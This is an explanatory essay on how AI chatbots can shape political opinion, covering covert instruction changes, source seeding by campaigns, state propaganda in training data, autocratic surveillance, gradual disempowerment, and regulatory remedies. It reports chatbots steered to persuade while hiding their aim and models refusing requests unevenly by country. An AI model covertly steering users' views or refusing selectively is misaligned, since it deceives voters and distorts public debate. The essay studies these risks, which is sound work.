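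xAI promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's instructions online. Outsiders can now read them, but they still cannot see the training text, the ratings or the choice of search results. Publishing the instructions did not prevent further problems. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI later reversed other changes after Grok gave racist answers. It also reports that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February.

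Users noticed the May change at once because it was clumsy, but a company could be more careful. In their experiment on hidden persuasion, Velez and colleagues had a second model check whether each remark about basic income sounded natural, and their software deleted closing paragraphs that sounded forced. Even so, eight weeks of such remarks barely moved opinions. The chatbot brought up basic income in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when arguing for it and 1.8 when arguing against it, because arguments in favour were easier to fit in. A company that instructs a chatbot to favour one side may therefore get more or less bias than it wanted.

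### Government rules in China and the United States

China's government supervises how software is configured as well as what it produces. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, explain that since March 2022 large platforms have had to register any recommendation system that could affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization", assess its risks and report changes. Similar rules for generative AI also require identity checks, content controls and human review of politically sensitive functions.

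Chinese developers train models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, although Farrell and Shalizi call this training spotty in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The political scientist Solomon Messing compared nine current models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Even in English it used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

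The US government has mainly used its power as a customer. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Guidance issued in December gave agencies until March 2026 to add this requirement to their purchasing rules. The order does not restrict what a chatbot may tell the public, but a company that sells much the same model to all its customers may prefer to change it for all of them. Officials who decide what counts as neutral can therefore gain influence over the answers ordinary users get.

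Officials would take a legal risk if they threatened the companies directly. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, two experts on free speech law cite the 2024 Supreme Court case *NRA v. Vullo*. A New York regulator had written to insurers, pressing them to drop the National Rifle Association as a customer, and the Court ruled that officials may not use such coercion to suppress speech. The ruling protects a company only if it is willing to resist, and Platformer found that none of the leading AI companies had publicly defended its right to let a chatbot criticise the president.

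Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, reports that the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, asked ten models for political criticism concerning ten countries, including the United States. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, both released after Trump's order, refused none of the requests. These results suggest that the opinion essay *Trusting Chatbots with Our Ballots (At the Worst Possible Moment)* is wrong to claim that the Trump administration already controls what chatbots say.

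The test did find a different kind of government influence. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer ones. The researchers were in Australia, where Thailand's ban on insulting its king does not apply, yet Gemini 3 Pro cited such laws in nearly all its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers requested against Trump but none of the five against China's leader, Xi Jinping. Five requests per leader is a small sample, but the pattern recurs across several companies' models. Two models refused nothing, so companies can evidently avoid the problem.

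### Campaigns that write for chatbots

People who cannot change a model can still influence its answers through source seeding, which means publishing material to change what models learn or retrieve. Source seeding can be honest. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic facts about him and left out his focus on small businesses. According to *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a New York Times story republished by The Straits Times, he posted questions and answers on his website, and the chatbots then connected his background with his policies, so voters who asked about him got better answers.

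The same technique lets a single person reach voters across the country. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, used AI to build the Ballot Brief, an election website meant to influence chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofit groups, but in a second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well. Voters would have no reason to suspect that one man's site was a source for so many answers. However, a citation does not prove that the site changed the answer, because a chatbot may cite it for a fact that other sites also give, such as a polling date.

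SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) describes partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers and have shaped chatbots' answers about important races.

Consultants now sell seeding as a service. The Texas company Visigent drew up a plan for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, according to a Reuters report described in 尧's *为成“首选”，美政治候选人为AI模型精心设计竞选信息* (2026). The campaign would publish hundreds of policy pages and quotations, buy space on sites that chatbots already cite, and post on YouTube and Reddit. It would then keep checking the chatbots' answers and revising the material until the answers matched his programme. Such services cost from a few hundred to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Reuters did not establish that Minogue's campaign had adopted the plan (EconoTimes, *Visigent Proposal Targets AI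 Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race*, 2026).

It is uncertain how well these services work. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines said that candidates have "more control than they realize", but he leads the team that built CampSight, a tool for this purpose. Six months before the midterms, most strategists interviewed by the Washington news site NOTUS had given chatbots little thought. Seeding probably works best in minor races. If a chatbot can find only ten pages about a candidate, eight new ones will dominate its answer, but they would make little difference for a famous senator who already has thousands.

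### State propaganda in search results and training text

How often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda is also disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots had repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites in 33% of its tests. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found false claims in only about 5% of answers. About 8% of answers linked to the network, often on subjects with few reputable sources. NewsGuard had chosen claims it knew the network was spreading and designed some of its prompts to elicit them, so its tests show that chatbots can repeat these claims, but not how often a typical user sees them.

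Propaganda in a model's training text is harder to detect because the model's answers don't link to it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of training documents for passages matching Chinese news that the state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company could not remove most of them by blocking those sites.

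To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2, a small model with little Chinese in its training text, on 6,400 scripted articles. Almost 80% of the time, the further-trained model's answers in Chinese favoured the Chinese government more than the original model's did. State-controlled but unscripted articles on the same events had a smaller effect, which suggests that the official wording matters, not only the subject or the language.

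The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. GPT-4o's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 84% of the time. Chinese writing may be more favourable to China for other reasons, but across 37 countries, models described governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. Messing, who worked on the study, repeated the main tests on current models and found the same pattern.

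Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, since the Chinese state wrote its articles for people. But governments now have a reason to influence models deliberately, and publishers who protect their work may unintentionally help them. Suppose there are 1,000 articles about a Chinese leader, of which the state scripted 200. If publishers block AI companies from half of the other 800, the state's share of the articles those companies can use rises from 20% to 33%.

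### Can leaders do without reluctant officials?

A government can also use models to run its own offices. In March 2025, Dean Ball, who soon afterwards became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that orders lose some of their meaning as they pass down a chain of managers. With AI, he argued, a leader could give an order to millions of agents and all of them would readily obey. Ball noted that this technology was arriving just as Trump's party was arguing that the president should have complete control of the executive branch.

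Bullock, Hammond and Krier describe two ways to build such a government. One is a single vast system that performs every task through one interface. The other is a set of agents that each apply clear and consistent rules to particular decisions.

Farrell and Shalizi point out that either system would still have to choose between goals that have no common measure. Suppose an employment agency can afford either a plan that creates 12,000 jobs in two years or one that creates 9,000 this winter. The first plan is better if a job this winter counts for 1.2 times as much as a later one, but the second is better if it counts for 1.5 times as much. They add that such choices arise at every level of an organisation, so a leader cannot settle them all in advance.

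Software cannot make such a choice objective, but a ruler might still let software make it. Human officials also make these choices without a formula. A model could guess what the ruler would want in each case, perhaps more faithfully than a civil servant who dislikes the ruler. But replacing officials with a model would remove the argument between people who see different sides of the problem, and the chance that one of them refuses to go along.

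Subordinates can also manipulate what a leader's software reads, as China's provincial officials once manipulated growth figures. In Mao's China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central government took grain that farmers needed, and more than 30 million people starved. A model that summarised those reports would have repeated the exaggeration, but one that compared them with satellite images of the fields might have exposed it. Detecting false reports therefore depends on the central government having sources that its subordinates don't control.

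Models could give subordinates another way to get around their orders. Farrell and Shalizi suggest that a government might use a model to explain how its general strategy applies to a particular case, such as the manufacture of ball bearings. But a model's answer can change with the wording of the question. An official who wants to build a factory could keep rephrasing the question until they get an answer that the factory fits the strategy.

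### Stronger autocrats with worse information

AI seems to help autocrats control unrest. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, compares Chinese government contracts with records of protest. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and these purchases reduced later unrest. Facial recognition suits this task because the police often already have a suspect's photograph and only need to find the person.

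It is much harder to predict who will become a dissident. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right about 99% of them. If *b* is the share of people who are threats, *s* the share of threats that the system catches and *f* the share of innocent people it flags by mistake, then the share of flagged people who are real threats is

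$\dfrac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}$

The system catches nearly all ten threats but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a threat. The government can tighten the threshold and miss real opponents, or loosen it and anger thousands of loyal citizens.

Greater accuracy would change this arithmetic, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of computing power can. If accuracy improved to 99.99%, the system would flag about 100 innocent people, and one flagged person in eleven would be a threat. A second, independent check on the 10,000 people first flagged could have the same effect. But that accuracy is hard to achieve when people are hiding what they think, and an autocrat may in any case be willing to harass 100 innocent people to catch ten opponents.

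*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (Yang, 2026) examines how people's caution affects the data a government uses to train its software. Citizens who fear punishment avoid saying what they think, so the government has fewer examples of dissent. The more it represses people, the less useful its data becomes. It can also use examples from abroad. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023) discusses an early version of the research, in which posts from uncensored Western social media improved a censorship model. But Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects such data to help only up to a point, because foreign dissidents write in a different style.

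A system that predicts poorly can still be useful to a government. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) found that automated censorship in China often departed from human censors' decisions, but that its main strength was profiling large numbers of users and sorting information. Control also does not always require accurate software. When depositors in Henan province wanted to protest about frozen savings in 2022, local officials reportedly stopped them from travelling by turning the health codes on their phones red. The officials knew who the depositors were and misused a system built for the pandemic.

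That episode also shows how abuse can weaken such a system. People who had accepted the codes as a health measure now had evidence that officials used them for politics. Protests against pandemic controls broke out in several cities that November, and the government soon lifted most of the restrictions, though people were angry for many other reasons too. Governments still need people to act on what the software finds. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that police officers and soldiers can shirk, defect or disobey. In January 2026, Iran's cameras did not prevent enormous protests, and the regime survived by having its forces shoot at the crowds.

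### Why do institutions serve people at all?

If autocrats still depend on their enforcers, one can ask what would happen if AI replaced the enforcers too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning a coup. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
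2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to function.
3. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a company that gains economic power can use it to change laws and public opinion.
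6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people may lose the ability to influence their own future, and in the worst case to secure food and shelter.

States need educated workers, willing taxpayers and loyal soldiers, which has given governments reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Suppose wages provide 80% of a state's tax revenue. If half of all workers strike, the state loses 40% of that revenue and has to negotiate. If AI companies do most of the work and wages provide only 10%, the same strike costs the state 5%, and it can wait for the strike to end.

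States that live on oil revenue show what might follow. They need less tax from their citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken two further restraints on the state. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey it. And if AI systems draft and interpret the law, citizens may no longer understand it well enough to use it against the state.

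All of this can happen without anybody wanting the final result. A ministry saves money if it replaces its clerks with AI and looks slow if it keeps them. The same pressure affects companies that compete for customers and countries that fear each other's armies.

### Objections to the argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy part of society to correct the others solves one problem by making another worse. If voters make the state share out the wealth that AI produces, for example, a citizen who loses her job can live on state payments and avoid poverty, but she then relies on a government that no longer needs her taxes. They also point out that influence between institutions can do harm, as when tobacco companies spent decades shaping both laws and public attitudes.

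Pensioners are a better counterexample. Few of them work or serve in the army, yet governments in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. This suggests that elections can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in states that still need other people's work, and many younger voters expect to draw a pension one day. It is unknown whether elections would protect people as well if the state needed hardly anyone's work.

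The evidence from oil states is also inconclusive. Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries despite its great oil wealth, while several Gulf monarchies are not democratic at all. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state depends less on its citizens. But Norway still needs its people to work as teachers, soldiers and civil servants, so its example tests only part of the argument.

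Critics also question whether the change will go that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that theories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Recent results in mathematics make continued technical progress more plausible, but the theories also depend on governments handing over most of the work of their offices, courts and armies, which could take decades or stop halfway. Yang's findings add a further obstacle, because a state will struggle to learn what people are doing if they fear it, however little it needs their labour.

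Kulveit and colleagues' strongest point is that people can best demand guarantees from a state while it still needs them, but the danger then looks remote and the savings from automation are immediate. In the example of the strike, workers could force the government to negotiate when wages provided 80% of its revenue. Once that share had fallen to 10%, they would have far more reason to strike but be much less likely to win.

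## Which rules and institutions could reduce the risks?

Earlier ways of informing and coordinating people also did harm before anyone restrained them. The safeguards usually came only after long campaigns, and each had gaps.

### How societies restrained earlier technologies

England got its first printing press in 1476. For centuries afterwards, libel law mainly protected the government, and printers could go to prison even for true criticism of it. In 1792, radical publishers and the politician Charles James Fox won juries the right to decide such cases, but truth did not become a defence to criminal libel until 1843. Libel law also lets people challenge false stories about themselves, though the rich can use it to suppress true ones. Robert Maxwell, the publisher who plundered his companies' pension funds, deterred reporters with libel writs until his death in 1991.

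Editors check stories before printing them and take the blame for mistakes. American newspaper editors adopted a national code of ethics in 1923, but nobody had to follow it. The main newspapers in Jackson, Mississippi, were still campaigning for segregation in the 1960s.

A Jackson television station, WLBT, did the same, but broadcasters needed a government licence. From 1949 the "fairness doctrine" required them to air contrasting views on controversial issues. Black residents and the United Church of Christ challenged WLBT's licence in 1964, and a court overturned its renewal five years later. But Democratic operatives also used complaints under the doctrine to harass conservative radio stations in the 1960s. The regulator abolished the doctrine in 1987.

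Britain capped candidates' campaign spending in 1883, after an unusually corrupt election. The cap covered only local campaigns, so parties' national spending remained unlimited until 2000, even as campaigning moved to national newspapers and billboards.

Deposit insurance is the best precedent for dealing with correlated choices. It removes a depositor's reason to withdraw money even when everyone else is withdrawing theirs. Members of the US Congress proposed it 150 times between 1886 and 1933, when Representative Henry Steagall got it passed over the big banks' objections. About 4,000 banks closed in 1933, but only nine insured banks failed in 1934, partly because the weakest had already closed. However, the insurance covers deposits only up to a limit. Most deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above that limit in March 2023, and customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

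### Testing for hidden steering

AI companies run their own tests for political bias. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores measure whether a model engages equally well with requests that express different political views. A model that wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the opposing one would score poorly.

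A model could treat both sides equally and still be inaccurate, by giving them equally long and equally mistaken answers. The scores also describe a model before its launch, and the company can change the model's standing instructions the next day. An average can also hide a slant on a single subject. If a test covered 100 subjects and a company slanted every answer about one of them, a score of 96% would fall only to about 95%, a drop equal to the difference between Anthropic's two models.

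Anthropic has published its method and test questions so that others can repeat the test, and three outside organisations are working with it on a broader review. An independent auditor could also check each subject separately. Detecting a five-point shift in one subject takes about 1,600 answers from each version of a model, so 100 subjects would take 160,000 answers from each version. At the usual 5% significance level, about five of the 100 subjects would appear to have shifted even if none had, so the auditor would need to retest every subject that appeared to shift.

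Auditors also need to see what ordinary users see. Anthropic adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation in its own app, so an auditor who uses the model outside the app may be testing something different. The main objection to audits is that somebody has to decide which answers are neutral, which is harder for abortion than for the date of an election.

### Links to official voting information

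Companies can send users to the official source when a question has an official answer. Before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI added registration deadlines, polling places and voting rules to ChatGPT, with links to election offices. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that the non-profit organisation Democracy Works compiles this information with state and local officials. Claude's app shows a banner that links to TurboVote, which Democracy Works also runs. An error in Democracy Works's information could therefore mislead users of both chatbots, though officials could also correct it for both at once.

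Anthropic asked Claude more than 600 questions about the midterms to test whether it would search the web. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. The other answers relied on what the model had learned in training, which may be out of date. A search can also find a poor source, as the success of the Ballot Brief showed.

Neither company has published evidence that these links leave voters better informed. People rarely click on links in AI search summaries, so putting the correct deadline in the answer itself probably helps more.

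### Proving that people are real

Companies try to stop their models from helping to fake public opinion. In Anthropic's simulated influence operations, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time. Anthropic also tested whether models could run a whole campaign by themselves. With safeguards removed, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, but they would still have needed substantial human direction. Refusals by these models do not stop an operator who downloads a different one.

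Schroeder and colleagues want social media platforms to monitor accounts continuously for coordination that is unlikely to be accidental, and they want public audits of that monitoring. No one would have to rule on whether a post is true. But real people also act together. If a council announces at noon that it will close a school, 200 parents may post similar complaints by one o'clock. Operators of fake accounts can train them to imitate such a burst, so the researchers expect detection to make manipulation more expensive rather than prevent it.

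Proof of personhood lets people show that they are human and, ideally, that they hold only one account. A council could mail a single-use code to each registered voter and accept one letter per code. The man who wrote ten letters against the bus lane could then send only one, unless he bought codes from his neighbours. But residents who are not registered to vote could no longer comment. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that dissidents may need anonymity to be safe. They suggest letting people prove that they are real and then post anonymously.

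The article also proposes an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, civil society groups and international bodies that would pool evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. It could combine AI companies' reports on their own users with data from social media platforms, if the platforms agreed to share it. The article reports no trial of any of its proposals.

### Testing many agents at once

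Regulators could test a whole population of agents, as in the traffic game, to find correlated choices before they do harm. A bank regulator might give the same rumour to 10,000 agents acting for simulated depositors and count how many try to withdraw money. The result would be only as realistic as the simulation, and the regulator would have to repeat the test whenever a company updated its model.

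Using a variety of models may not be enough to reduce correlation. In Ross and colleagues' trading scenarios, capable models acted alike even when they came from different companies, so a rule that merely spread customers across several companies might achieve little. But the study was small and may have missed a difference between companies, and the researchers do not know whether the pattern holds outside finance.

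It is also unclear who would be responsible for a failure. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation usually assumes a firm understands and controls the tools it uses. With AI agents, the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while a bank using the model knows its own business but may not know those weaknesses. Neither can see what other banks' agents are about to do.

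Deposit insurance suggests a different approach, which is to make matching choices less harmful instead of trying to prevent them.

### Paying for the news that models use

Australia and Canada have already tried to make technology companies pay for news. Australia's 2021 law pushed Google and Facebook into deals with publishers, but Facebook's owner, Meta, announced in 2024 that it would not renew its own. Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

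AI companies could respond in the same way, which would make their chatbots rely more on free press releases and propaganda. Competition rules could help by letting small newspapers bargain together for payment, or by letting publishers refuse to appear in Google's AI summaries without disappearing from its search results. No study has yet shown that such payments would keep reporters covering council meetings, and a publisher could take the money and still cut staff.

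### Warning people about persuasion

A short warning can make people harder for AI to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Some participants first received a warning that language models can sound confident but be wrong, can be instructed to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. All participants then talked with a model that was trying to change their views. GPT-4.1 argued about housing in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the second.

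The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%), which was only about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would take, in addition to warning them, made no detectable difference. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

The experiments measured attitudes only straight after the conversation, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. Every participant also talked to a model set up to persuade them, so the results do not show whether a warned user would wrongly dismiss a balanced answer.

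Labelling a chatbot as AI does not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a campaign's chatbot about one of 60 policies. Their attitudes moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. They moved only 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which position it would argue for and that it should hide its aim. The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without it.

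Disclosing a chatbot's instructions works only if its operator is honest about them. A general warning has the advantage of not depending on the operator.

Warnings could also weaken useful persuasion, such as conversations that talk people out of conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (2026), belief in a conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points among participants who knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The study did not detect a smaller drop than without the warning, but its margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved the effect.

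In an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion had little effect. They draw the hopeful conclusion that a company would have to persuade people openly to make much difference, and that regulators can deal with open persuasion more easily.

### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act relies on the kind of label that failed in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to AI. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that companies must also label deepfakes, and that developers of the most advanced models must address the risk of harmful manipulation. The act also requires AI developers to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, but it does not make them pay for news. It bans some manipulative AI systems, but only if they are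 likely to cause significant harm, so the ban might not cover a chatbot that gives slightly slanted answers about a tax.

Stricter rules will apply to AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. Legislators have postponed the rules for this category of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A general-purpose chatbot may not be covered, because it is not intended to influence votes.

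The Digital Services Act regulates large online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reports that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. The company must assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to elections. It must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. The duties may not cover answers that draw only on the model's training.

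EU rules on political advertising require ads to carry a label and name their sponsor, but according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the rules do not govern AI chatbots. Britain's 1883 law had a similar gap once it no longer matched how parties campaigned.

### American law and voluntary agreements

No US federal law requires a chatbot's political answers to be accurate or neutral, and the First Amendment would make such a law hard to defend in court. Federal rules restrict automated calls that use AI-generated voices. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire $6 million. OpenAI supports a bill that would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates.

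State laws mostly address deception too. Since 2019, California has barred people from trying to influence a vote with a bot that hides its artificial identity. More than half the states have rules on election deepfakes, but a federal judge struck down one of California's laws on free speech grounds in 2025. None of these rules would stop a chatbot that identifies itself as AI from giving slanted answers.

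Voluntary agreements have concentrated on other dangers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord names risks including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, but makes no specific commitment on elections, persuasion or fake public opinion. It creates no legal duties, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation.

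Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Its text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), commits them to common methods for evaluating advanced models, warnings about serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. It concentrates on dangerous misuse and loss of control and does not mention elections or public opinion. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. Signers could still use the same arrangements to compare how persuasive or politically slanted their models are.

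### Who would enforce neutrality?

Rules about how chatbots answer political questions could give governments the same power to slant answers that the rules are meant to limit. Suppose a law requires chatbots to be neutral, and a regulator appointed by the president decides what counts as neutral. The regulator could call criticism of the president biased, and a company might soften its chatbot's answers to avoid a costly legal case, even one it would probably win. President Trump's order on "woke" AI already requires officials to make a similar judgement when they buy models. Schroeder and colleagues warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms, and that politicians are among the most prolific sources of misleading information.

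After the war, West Germany tried to protect broadcasting from the state because the Nazis had used radio for propaganda. Boards representing parties, churches, unions and other groups oversaw the public broadcasters. In 1961 the Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from creating a television channel under federal control. Politicians still gained influence through the boards, and in 2014 the court limited them to a third of the board seats at the broadcaster ZDF.

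The more discretion a rule gives officials, the easier it is to abuse. A minister who wants to change a chatbot's answers could do little with a rule that companies must publish their chatbots' standing instructions, but much more with a ban on "manipulative" answers. Officials can abuse even a disclosure rule by enforcing it only against companies they dislike, so it needs independent courts and several auditors who publish their methods.

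Having no rules is also risky, because officials can still pressure companies in private. Voters may never learn of that pressure, whereas they can read a published rule and companies can challenge it in court.

### What has been tested

Only the measures against persuasion have been tested in randomised trials. The table compares the evidence for each remedy with what the law requires.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Legal duty in December 2026 |
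|---|---|---|
| Warning about persuasion | Two experiments: roughly halved the effect | None |
| Disclosure of a chatbot's instructions | One experiment: roughly halved the effect | None for chatbots in general |
| Label identifying a chatbot as AI | One experiment: no meaningful effect on persuasion | Required in the EU |
| Company neutrality tests | Published scores, but no evidence that they prevent hidden steering | None |
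| Outside audits | Small audits of answers, but no test of whether audits change companies' behaviour | EU law requires risk audits of ChatGPT's search function |
| Links to official voting information | Tests of how often models search, but not of what voters learn | None |
| Detection of coordinated accounts | Platforms use it, but nobody has shown that it would stop AI swarms | Large platforms in the EU must address election risks |
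| Proof of personhood and the AI Influence Observatory | Proposals, with no trial against AI swarms | None |
| Tests of whole populations of agents | Games and simulated markets | None |
| Payments to news publishers | Mixed results with search and social media, untested for AI answers | EU copyright duties, but no general duty to pay |

Some of these gaps would be cheap to fill. Before the next election, for example, OpenAI or Anthropic could show official voting links to a random half of the users who ask about voting and give the other half the ordinary answer. The company could then ask both groups when and where they can vote.
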